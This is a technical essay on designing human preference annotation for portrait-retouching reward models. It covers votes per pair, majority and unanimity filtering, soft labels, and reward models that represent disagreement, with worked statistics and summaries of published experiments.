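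An experiment could separate the effect of noticing flaws in discussion from the effect of conforming to the group. Experts would judge some portraits with planted flaws, such as a half-erased eyebrow, and others that differ only in smoothing. They would vote privately before the discussion, right after it, and alone a week later. If discussion mainly reveals flaws, votes on the planted flaws should change and stay changed. If votes on smoothing also converge and then move back toward the original votes, people were conforming. Until someone runs this test, it seems safest to let experts discuss flaws but vote privately on taste.

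### A labelling form for portraits

These results suggest splitting "which is better?" into several questions, each with its own type of instructions and answer format. Annotators would see the original portrait, its purpose and the client's request before answering.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the retouch do what the client asked? | Yes, partly or no, for each version | Guidelines |
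| Does it have technical flaws, such as halos or smeared hair? | Yes or no, for each version | Guidelines |
| Does it change the face's shape or remove a permanent feature without a request? | Yes or no, for each version | Guidelines |
| Which skin do you personally prefer? | A, B or no preference | Taste |
| Which colour and light do you personally prefer? | A, B or no preference | Taste |
| Which image would you personally choose for this purpose? | A, B, the original or no preference | Taste |

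The question about the client's request is included because a retouch that changes almost nothing will pass the other two checks. For example, when Jiang and colleagues ranked 16 image editors, GLM-Image had the highest rating for preserving the image and the lowest for following instructions. The question about permanent features follows from their definition of portrait beautification, which requires the person to remain recognisable.

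Annotators who fail a version should also mark which guideline it broke. *Let Guidelines Guide You (2024)* proposes recording the guidelines behind each label, because most projects don't keep that information. If two annotators disagree, the developer can then see whether they applied different rules or saw different things in the image.

A version that fails a guideline check would lose to one that passes, whatever the annotator's taste. If both versions pass, only the taste answers would count, and the developer shouldn't assume a tie. Annotators will probably agree less on taste, because the checks will already have decided the easy cases. Their disagreements about taste are information about the customers, but if they often disagree on a guideline question, that is a reason to rewrite the guideline. Nobody has tested this form, and six questions take longer to answer than one, so a pilot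 should check whether the extra answers are worth the time.

The amount of smoothing, the warmth of the skin tone, the brightness and the final choice should stay matters of taste. The five dimensions that Yang and colleagues scored for BeautyGRPO mix questions that a rule can settle with questions of taste, since blemish removal can follow a rule but the right amount of smoothing depends on the viewer. But a passport photo has to look like its owner, and a studio may want every portrait in its house style. In those cases the developer can add a smoothing rule to the guidelines, and the labels will then show how well a retouch meets that standard, not how many people like it.

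## How many people should judge each pair, and which pairs should be kept?

Guidelines can settle whether a retouch wrongly removed a mole, but annotators will still disagree about smoothing. Asking several annotators about each pair and taking the majority choice gives a more reliable label. The table shows how often a small panel's majority picks the version that most people prefer.

| Population's vote | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
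|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 75–25 | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote removes nearly all the errors on a pair when people split 90–10, but only a fifth of them when people split 60–40. Gains in real data are modest too. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77% in a well-known dataset of summaries.

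Showing that a narrow majority is real takes far more votes. The 95% margin of error for a vote share p is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of votes. Telling 60% from an even split requires a margin of at most 10 percentage points, which takes about 90 votes. Telling 55% from an even split takes about 380. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same calculation and conclude that measuring every pair this well would cost too much.

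Even these numbers are too low, because about half of all samples from a population split 60–40 will show a majority smaller than 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the majority, a developer needs about 190 votes if the population is split 60–40 and about 780 if it is split 55–45.

### Three thousand votes

Since a reward model learns from many similar portraits at once, the practical question is whether to collect, say, one vote on each of 3,000 pairs or three votes on each of 1,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preferences between chatbot answers, estimates that each labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 3,000 votes cost $300 to $2,100.

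Take a developer who wants to estimate the average support for light smoothing across all portraits. With N pairs and K votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

V(between pairs)/N + V(within a pair)/(NK).

If average support is 60% and varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance between pairs is 0.04 and the average variance within a pair is 0.20. The variance of the estimated average is then 0.000080 for 3,000 pairs judged once and 0.000107 for 1,000 pairs judged three times. Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs are therefore as precise as 2,250 single votes on different pairs, because a second vote on the same pair gives no information about other pairs.

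This assumes that new pairs are free. If preparing a pair costs as much as one vote, the best number of votes per pair in this example is √(0.20/0.04), or about two. If it costs as much as ten votes, perhaps because a professional retoucher makes the candidates, the best number is about seven.

Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label lets us estimate the vote share, shows how much information majority labels lose. The majority label from three votes carries as much information as 2.2 single votes on a 60–40 pair, but only about one on a 90–10 pair. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on majority labels made more classification errors and gave less accurate probabilities than models trained on every vote.

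*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared two ways of using the same budget of 12,000 labels, either labelling 12,000 examples once or labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority label. It tested four language tasks, including detecting offensive posts and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every model scored higher with single labels on every task. Averaged over three models, the scores for offensive posts were 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority labels, and the scores for the sentence pairs were 58.7 and 56.9.

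They also tried labelling 10,000 examples once, then buying two more labels for the 1,000 that looked most likely to be wrong. The best version picked the examples that the model fitted worst, and scored 81.6 and 59.1 on the same two tasks. For portraits, the same rule would pick many votes for porcelain skin because they are unusual. Two more annotators would often outvote the original annotator, so the developer should keep all three votes instead of only the majority label.

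*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2008 experiment in which repeated labels worked better than single labels for certain decision trees when the labels were very noisy. None of these experiments used preference pairs, but the evidence for modern language models favours labelling more examples over collecting more votes on each one.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) suggests making better use of limited human effort by having annotators pick the best of several images instead of the better of two. It equates picking the best of N images with log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Eight images need seven comparisons over three rounds, so the method saves effort only if people can spot the best image at a glance.

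### What a unanimity rule removes

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. The table shows how requiring five matching votes changes a dataset that starts with equal numbers of four kinds of pair.

| Population's vote | Chance that all five agree | Share of dataset before | Share of dataset after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 6% | 25% | 6% |
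| 60–40 | 9% | 25% | 9% |
| 75–25 | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| 90–10 | 59% | 25% | 60% |

The rule discards three quarters of the pairs, and most of the pairs it keeps are easy to judge. It also keeps some pairs on which people in general are evenly split but the five judges happened to agree, and the dataset records these as clear wins.

Keeping only the pairs that annotators agree on is a good way to remove mistakes when the question has a right answer, such as whether an edit erased part of an eyebrow. When five annotators who are each right 90% of the time agree, they are almost never all wrong. On questions of taste, the rule removes the pairs that show where opinion changes. A competent editing model seldom erases an eyebrow, so a retoucher using it mostly has to choose between versions such as smoothing levels of 30 and 40, and the filtered dataset has few examples of that choice.

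Filtering also inflates the reward gaps. If a share p of people prefer A, then among pairs with m unanimous votes, the chance that A won is

p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m).

If a developer keeps only the pairs on which all m voters agree, the log-odds that a kept label favors A are m · ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A. The best-fitting reward gap is therefore m times the correct one. For a 60–40 preference and five votes, the gap grows from 0.41 to 2.03, and the model predicts that 88% of people prefer A. As with majority labels, the decision boundary stays in place but is harder to locate. Five votes on an evenly split pair carry 5 units of information if the model learns from all of them, about 3.5 if it learns from the majority label, and 1.6 on average if the developer discards every pair without a unanimous vote.

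### Experiments on filtered preferences

Gooding and Mansoor, at Google, ran an early test in 2023 of how agreement affects reward models. From human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one reproduced the range of agreement in the full dataset, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on the set that reproduced the full range was the most accurate, and the model trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate.

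They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
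| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that models learn different aspects of quality from pairs with different levels of agreement. The poor results for low agreement are convincing, unlike the finer differences. They acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement as the set built to reproduce the full range. Yet the models trained on these two sets differ by 0.34 in their correlation with factual consistency, almost as much as the 0.40 between the high-agreement and full-range models. Something other than agreement, perhaps the choice of pairs, must explain much of this variation.

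Reward models trained on pairs with a range of agreement again gave the best results when used to train a summariser, and those trained on low-agreement pairs gave the worst. The evaluation measured the summaries' overlap with reference texts and included no human judgements.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), who develop AI chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, made a more direct comparison in *CharacterFlywheel*. For each pair of replies, three annotators judged which was more engaging. The researchers built three training sets from the votes: one with only the unanimous pairs, one with every vote on every pair, and one with a single randomly chosen vote per pair. They trained two kinds of reward model, one that scores each reply separately and one that reads both replies together. The table shows the models' accuracy on two test sets.

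| Training labels | Separate scores, random single votes | Separate scores, unanimous pairs | Joint reading, random single votes | Joint reading, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Every vote | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random vote per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

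The choice of training labels made little difference. On the unanimous test pairs, the three trained versions were within 0.8 points of one another for both kinds of model. Nie and colleagues don't report how many pairs they used, so differences this small could be chance. Collecting one vote per pair costs a third as much as collecting three, and the single-vote labels worked about as well as the unanimous ones. The researchers add that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

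Lin and colleagues found a clear benefit from filtering, but they filtered by reward gap instead of by votes. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest gaps, and trained a second reward model on those pairs. They then used the second model to train a chatbot, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the chatbot's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Chatbot | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
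|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |

Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and report the best result for each chatbot, which exaggerates the gains. Discarding pairs at random also seemed to improve Mistral by 4.5 points, which suggests that the results vary considerably by chance. Still, the large-gap subsets beat the random ones for all three chatbots. Performance tended to fall when the researchers kept less than about half of the data. They attribute this to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

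Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They compare the loss from a single label with the loss from the full vote share, and argue that the two differ least on pairs with large gaps. But they treat a pair's vote share and its predicted reward gap as unrelated in their formula. If the model correctly gives an evenly split pair a reward gap of zero, the loss is the same whichever response the label favors, so using a single label causes no error.

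A large reward gap also doesn't necessarily mean that people agree unanimously. The reward gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured did not help identify disputed pairs. Lin and colleagues checked their filter by having GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. Its answers were more consistent when the gap was large, but one model's consistency doesn't show whether different people agree.

### Easy pairs and close pairs

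*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) gives the opposite advice, to spend labels on pairs with small predicted gaps. Its experiments used an automatic annotator instead of people. Careful pair selection may not help with human votes. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), methods that selected informative pairs did no better than random selection when the labels came from a crowd. According to the paper, this was probably because the crowd held several distinct preferences that the models couldn't represent.

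The conflicting advice makes more sense if we separate the two things a reward model has to learn. Write the reward gap as d = b(x − c), where x is some property of the pair, such as the midpoint of its smoothing levels. The boundary is at c, and b is the slope. If p is the vote share, one vote carries information in proportion to

- p(1 − p) about the location c, which is highest for evenly split pairs;
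- d² · p(1 − p) about the slope b, which is zero for evenly split pairs and highest at a vote of about 92–8.

A 60–40 pair gives only 9% as much information about the slope as a 92–8 pair, so a model trained only on close pairs doesn't reliably learn which qualities matter, as with the low-agreement set of summaries. If it is trained only on easy pairs, it learns that people dislike damaged eyebrows but can't reliably predict how much smoothing they will find excessive.

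Gooding and Mansoor sensibly suggest that developers create and label easy pairs automatically and save annotators' time for close ones. For portraits, a program could add halos or smear hair in a good retouch and label the undamaged version the winner. Annotators would vote on differences in smoothing, colour and light.

### Filtering a test set

A unanimity rule does less harm in a test set if the test is meant to check whether the reward model notices clear differences. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,251 pairs of edited images, built with eight image-editing experts. Three annotators first reviewed the edits and proposed pairs, discussing ambiguous cases or removing them. Five annotators then checked each proposed pair and kept it only if all five agreed that the task was valid and the preference correct. A reward model that fails on such a pair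 has very likely made a mistake.

Checking a proposed winner is easier than choosing one, so five confirmations are weaker evidence than five independent votes. More importantly, the benchmark contains only unanimous pairs, so it can't show how a model handles disputed ones. Two reward models might both prefer an intact eyebrow to a damaged one, but on a disputed smoothing pair, the first might predict a 55–45 vote and the second 99–1. They would get the same score on the unanimous pairs, though only the first has learned how people feel about smoothing. Users may also agree with a model less often than its score suggests, because the benchmark leaves out the pairs on which they disagree with each other.

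Nie and colleagues argue that test sets need several votes per pair because single votes are too noisy to reveal improvement. In their experiment, training raised the joint-reading model's accuracy by an average of 5.4 points on unanimous pairs but only 1.8 on random single votes. However, unanimous pairs take more votes to collect. If each pair gets three votes and 40% of pairs are unanimous, 3,000 votes yield 400 unanimous pairs, compared with 3,000 single-vote pairs. The sampling error is about 2.7 times as large with 400 pairs, which nearly cancels the advantage of measuring a gain three times as large. For the model that scores replies separately, the average gain on single votes was only 0.4 points, so the unanimous test would still be better.

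For ordinary majority labels, Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per test item is the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers, given a large enough budget. If each vote is correct with probability q, a majority of three increases the expected difference between the classifiers' scores by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. But the same budget then covers only a third as many items, which increases the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The theorem assumes that items are cheap, that the right answer is the population's majority choice, and that labelling errors don't favour the worse classifier. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for machine translation, where rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

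Testing whether a model predicts the spread of votes requires many votes per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models using the voting patterns in real datasets. For comments rated as toxic or not, detecting the better model by its accuracy took 2,500 votes, with one vote per comment. A measure that compares the full spread of votes needed 1,000, but the best design put 120 votes on each comment and so covered only about eight comments. That is too few to represent the variety in a portrait collection, so a practical test would need more items and probably more votes in total.

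### Experts or customers

The number of votes matters less if the voters' tastes differ from those of the intended users. Suppose experts' ideal smoothing levels average 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and customers' average 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the midpoint between two retouches' smoothing levels is 0.5, 69% of experts choose the lighter retouch and 69% of customers choose the heavier one. One random customer therefore picks the customers' favourite 69% of the time, but the majority of five experts picks it only 17% of the time, and adding more experts lowers that figure further.

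These numbers are invented, but experts and other annotators do differ. Gooding and Mansoor cite studies in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries didn't correlate with experts' ratings, and treat the experts as more reliable. That is reasonable for factual consistency, which requires careful reading. But for a portrait that a customer will buy, the model should predict the customer's taste.

Mixing the groups can hide such differences. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that each pair in MultiPref has two votes from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowd workers. A 2–2 result could mean that the experts disagreed with the crowd workers or that each group was divided, and the individual labels are needed to tell which.

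Experts usually cost more, too. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels at an assumed $1 each with weaker ones at $0.10, on five tasks with right answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, buying only accurate ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. This could guide spending on a question with a right answer, such as whether an edit has halos, but smoothing is a matter of taste, so an expert's vote on it isn't a more accurate version of a customer's.

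The number of annotators matters as well as the number of votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relied on fewer than 20 trained annotators. If five people judge every portrait in a dataset, and ideal smoothing levels have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average ideal will typically differ from the population's by about 0.09 (0.2/√5), however many portraits they judge. With 100 people, the typical difference is 0.02. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a related effect in test sets. When its simulations accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item for a set of chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of error.

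Nie and colleagues asked trained annotators to judge how engaging replies were, then tested the resulting chatbots on real users. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. A retouching company could run a similar check by recording which version customers keep when the choice is free.

With 3,000 votes available for smoothing, a company could reasonably recruit at least 100 customers and collect single votes on 2,000 different pairs for training. The other 1,000 votes could go to a test set of 50 pairs with 20 votes each, which would measure each vote share with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Experts would check the guideline questions separately. Nobody has tested this split, and a company whose candidate retouches are expensive to make should collect more votes on fewer training pairs.

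## Can one reward model represent a spread of opinion?

An ordinary reward model gives each retouch a single number, so a retouch that divides people can get the same score as one that everyone finds passable. Researchers have tried to preserve the difference without building separate models for different people. Depending on the method, this requires vote counts, graded answers, several ratings of each output, or just one human label plus votes from an AI model.

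### Soft labels from vote counts

Suppose three of five annotators prefer the lightly smoothed version A, so the soft label is 0.6. If d is the reward gap, the loss is

loss = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d).

| Reward gap | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is 0.41, which matches the vote. If the gap starts at 1, training therefore moves the two rewards closer together, even though most annotators prefer A.

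A soft label doesn't show how many people voted. Three votes out of five and 60 out of 100 both give 0.6. A 5–0 vote gives 1, the same as a majority label. A developer can allow for small samples by adding one imaginary vote to each side. A 5–0 vote then gives 6/7, and the reward gap that best fits the label is 1.79 instead of infinity.

In experiments by Fang and colleagues, soft labels improved the reward models' predicted probabilities but not always their accuracy. On RewardBench, a model trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels, while a model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.4% with soft labels and 77.7% with majority labels. When they used their reward models to train a chatbot, they saw its quality decline quickly with majority labels but didn't report a decline with soft labels. They measured quality using a stronger reward model rather than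 human ratings.

Many datasets have only one vote per pair. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made soft labels for such data by training ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. It averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair and used σ(average gap) as the soft label for the recorded winner. In HH-RLHF, the average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models' average reward was higher for the recorded loser.

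In one of these pairs, the question is how to study for a test. The recorded winner is "That's a tough one", and the loser is a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap is −5.86, so the soft label is 0.003, which practically reverses the vote. The method seems good at finding such mistakes. GPT-4's choice matched the recorded label in 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest average gap, but in only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

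Ten copies of one model all learn from the same votes, so they are likely to share the majority's taste rather than differ as ten people would. A sincere vote for porcelain skin could get a soft label near zero just because it is unusual.

### Thresholds for graded answers

When annotators say how much better the winner is, developers can require a larger reward gap for a stronger preference, give strong preferences more weight in the loss, or assign a soft label to each grade, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". Developers have to choose the numbers used in all three approaches.

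Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the numbers from the data. Their ordinal model places thresholds along the reward gap, with one grade between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. If t₁ separates "no difference" from "slightly better" and t₂ separates "slightly better" from "much better", then

P(A slightly better) = σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's answer. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 and a reward gap of 1, the probability of "slightly better" is 0.622 − 0.378 = 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. This gap, midway between the two thresholds, gives the lowest loss for a single "slightly better", whereas a single vote in the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best gap.

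The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks, calculated from the published results for three language models trained on each of two datasets. The ordinal model is the version with the same thresholds in both directions.

| Use of the graded answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Larger required gap | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| More weight in the loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Fixed soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
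| Learned thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The ordinal model has the best averages, but it came first in only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. It made fewer errors than plain Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, though that test used just one language model and one dataset.

The model also predicted the exact grade on a seven-level scale for 29.7% of 448 held-out pairs, compared with 10.9% to 16.1% for the older methods with thresholds added after training. This comparison looks too favourable to the model. Always predicting the most common of the seven grades would be right at least 14.3% of the time, and two of the three older methods did worse than that, probably because their thresholds fitted badly.

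The ordinal model makes good use of the strength of a preference, but it can't represent strong preferences that point in opposite directions. Suppose half the annotators call A much better and the other half call B much better. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is then zero. With the thresholds above, the model predicts that 24% of annotators see no difference and only 36% have a strong preference, when all of them have one. Moving the thresholds can't correct this, because the model uses the same ones for every pair.

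### Rewards with a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a normal distribution for each output instead of one number. The mean m is how much people like the output on average, and the standard deviation s is how much their opinions vary. The difference between two rewards then has

mean = m(A) − m(B), and variance = s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ · s(A) · s(B).

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators who rate similar outputs similarly. Zhang and colleagues made it proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, and used it only during training.

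A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted probabilities of these answers closer to the annotators' actual answers by reducing KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between them.

In each of two example pairs of portraits, the light version's mean reward is 0.5 higher, and we treat the two versions' rewards as uncorrelated. In the first pair, the rewards have standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.2, so their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.81 + 1.44) = 1.5. The chance that an annotator finds the light version much better, meaning a difference above 1.5, is 1 − Φ((1.5 − 0.5)/1.5) = 1 − Φ(0.67) = 25%. In the second pair, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5.

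| Annotator's answer | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Light much better | 25% | 2% |
| Light slightly better | 25% | 48% |
| No difference | 25% | 48% |
| Strong slightly better | 16% | 2% |
| Strong much better | 9% | Almost 0% |

If ten annotators chose these five answers 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 times respectively, the KL divergence would be 0.02 for the wide spread and 1.67 for the narrow one. Training would therefore widen the predicted spread for this pair without having to change the means.

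To find disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate |m(A) − m(B)| − λ(s(A) + s(B)), with λ tuned on separate data. Lower values suggest a dispute. If λ is 0.5, the wide pair scores −0.55 and the narrow pair scores 0.15, even though the difference in means is the same for both.

The table compares this model with plain Bradley–Terry, which couldn't identify disputed pairs, and with an earlier mean-and-variance model that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. The earlier model learns only from which response won, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences.

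| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' version | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model detects disputes better than chance without losing accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.615 is low for practical use. If 11% of pairs are strongly disputed, as in MultiPref, and the scores of disputed and other pairs follow normal curves of equal width, flagging the 20% of pairs rated most likely to be disputed would catch about a third of the strongly disputed ones. Five in six flagged pairs would be false alarms.

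The five-way classifier predicts what share of annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It multiplies the probability of a 1 by that of a 5 to flag answers likely to receive both extreme scores. A normal distribution cannot represent this split because it has a single peak, at the average.

Zhang and colleagues' model also doesn't allow the correlation ρ to be negative, which could be a problem for portraits. Someone who loves porcelain skin will probably dislike visible pores, so ratings of strong and light smoothing should be negatively correlated. The network would then have to overestimate the spread of each rating to match the votes.

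### What pairwise votes leave open

Fang and colleagues prove that simple choices between outputs can't determine both a mean and a variance. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' model avoids this problem because its fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 set the unit of measurement.

Fang and colleagues' own solution adds two coarse quality labels, called anchors, for each output. Suppose 84% of people call a retouch acceptable and 50% call it good. If "acceptable" means a reward above 0 and "good" means a reward above 1, a normal distribution of rewards that fits these figures must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the share calling it acceptable falls to 69% and the share calling it good stays at 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

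A model trained on MultiPref with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, depending on the source of the anchors, compared with 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without them. On a benchmark of human preferences, however, none of the anchored versions beat plain Bradley–Terry with soft labels, which scored 59.3%.

The anchors also came from other AI models, not from groups of people. They bring in a capable model's judgement of quality, which could explain much of the improvement on RewardBench. The variance the network learns from them doesn't have to match how much people disagree.

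*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal curve with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, learned from ordinary preference pairs. The paper argues that such a model can capture disagreement because its distributions can have several peaks, but the votes on one pair don't determine which retouch's distribution should have them. Suppose A wins 60–40. Everyone might rate A at 3, while 60% rate B at 2 and 40% rate it at 4. Or everyone might rate B at 3, while 60% rate A at 4 and 40% rate it at 2. Both cases produce the same votes, but people disagree about B in the first and about A in the second.

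Separate ratings of each response would settle the question, and HelpSteer2 has them. *Diffusion Reward Models* uses these ratings to test a model that can learn a reward distribution of any shape. Like an image generator, a small network starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sampled rewards.

The samples formed separate clusters for 37.6% of answers whose human scores were at most one point apart, and for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high scores. The model therefore predicts divided opinion more often when people disagreed, but it also does so for more than a third of the answers on which they largely agreed.

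### An image reward model with uncertainty

HPSv3, the image reward model by Ma and colleagues, also predicts a mean and a spread for each image. Its loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, averaged over all the rewards that the two images might have:

P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(r(A) − r(B)), with each r drawn from its image's normal distribution.

The averaging moves predictions closer to 50%. If A's mean is 2 higher than B's, the model predicts that A wins 88% of the time when both standard deviations are 0, about 82% when both are 1, and about 73% when both are 2. Raising both standard deviations from 0 to 2 lowers the loss from 2.1 to 1.3 if an annotator chooses B, but raises it from 0.13 to 0.31 if the annotator chooses A. Training should therefore increase the spread for kinds of images where the votes often contradict the means.

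But a gap of 1 with no spread also gives 73%. The network can't learn from one pair whether people differ widely or just find the two images similar.

Ma and colleagues trained the same network with the ordinary loss and with the uncertainty-aware one.

| Test set | Ordinary loss | Uncertainty-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% |
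| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% |

The new loss scored slightly better on all four tests. The scores measure only how often the model picks the right winner, and none of the tests compares the predicted spread with the annotators' votes.

The training data also contained little direct evidence of disagreement. Ma and colleagues kept newly annotated pairs only if their confidence score was at least 0.95, which left 652,000. They added 620,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney without this filter, and 250,000 that another model had selected from an older dataset. The spread must have come largely from conflicts between the labels of similar pairs. That may be why accuracy rose most on Pick-a-Pic, where each label comes from a single user's choice.

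Ma and colleagues could run a better test by checking whether HPSv3 predicts a larger spread for the pairs that the filter removed. This would be easy because 9 to 19 people judged every new pair, including the removed ones. For portraits, the check should use two edits of the same face, since a high spread might otherwise reflect an unusual face.

### Votes made by a language model

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to add a measure of disagreement to datasets with one human label per pair. They asked the language model Llama 3 70B to judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and turned the ten votes into a margin:

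margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5.

The margin is 1 for a 10–0 vote, 0.2 for 6–4 and 0 for 5–5. The training loss is −log σ(r(w) − r(l) − margin), where the human label still determines the winner w and the loser l. The margin pushes the rewards further apart on pairs where the synthetic votes agree. On a 5–5 pair, the loss is the ordinary one for the human label. Using the synthetic vote share as a soft label would represent the disagreement more directly.

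To test the method, three annotators looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On questions with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

This is weak evidence that the votes helped. The group that improved had only 106 pairs, so the increase could be chance. The researchers also compared an existing model with a new version they had trained themselves, and choosing the best settings for the new version could have improved it even without the margin. Three people's guesses about public opinion are also not the same as a public vote.

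Ten answers from one model are unlikely to be a good substitute for the answers of ten people. How much they vary depends on the model's confidence and how much randomness the developer allows. If the model picks light smoothing 95% of the time, all ten votes will go to it in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰), even if the public is split 60–40. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a language model that could declare ties picked a winner about as often on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves note that the evidence is mixed on whether models can substitute for varied human opinion, and that synthetic votes could misrepresent some groups.

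A developer who wants to use synthetic votes should first collect them for a few hundred portrait pairs with known human vote shares. If the pairs on which the model's votes split 5–5 aren't the ones that divide people, its votes add little to the single human label.

### Using the predicted spread

A reward model that predicts disagreement is only useful if the developer acts on the prediction, and the right action depends on why annotators disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes separating the variance in annotations caused by inconsistent answers from the variance caused by stable differences in preference. Giving inconsistent votes less weight makes sense, but doing the same to consistent minority votes would suppress a real preference. None of the variance models described here separates these two causes.

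One option is to set aside the comparisons where the reward model is most uncertain. *Diffusion Reward Models* measures uncertainty by how often sampled rewards rank two answers in the opposite order from the model's overall prediction. In a test of helpfulness, accuracy rose from 80.8% on all comparisons to 88.1% when the most uncertain 30% were set aside. In three related tests, it rose by 4.6 to 7.0 points. But an ordinary reward model can also be used this way, by setting aside pairs with small reward gaps, and these tests don't show how much better sampled rewards are.

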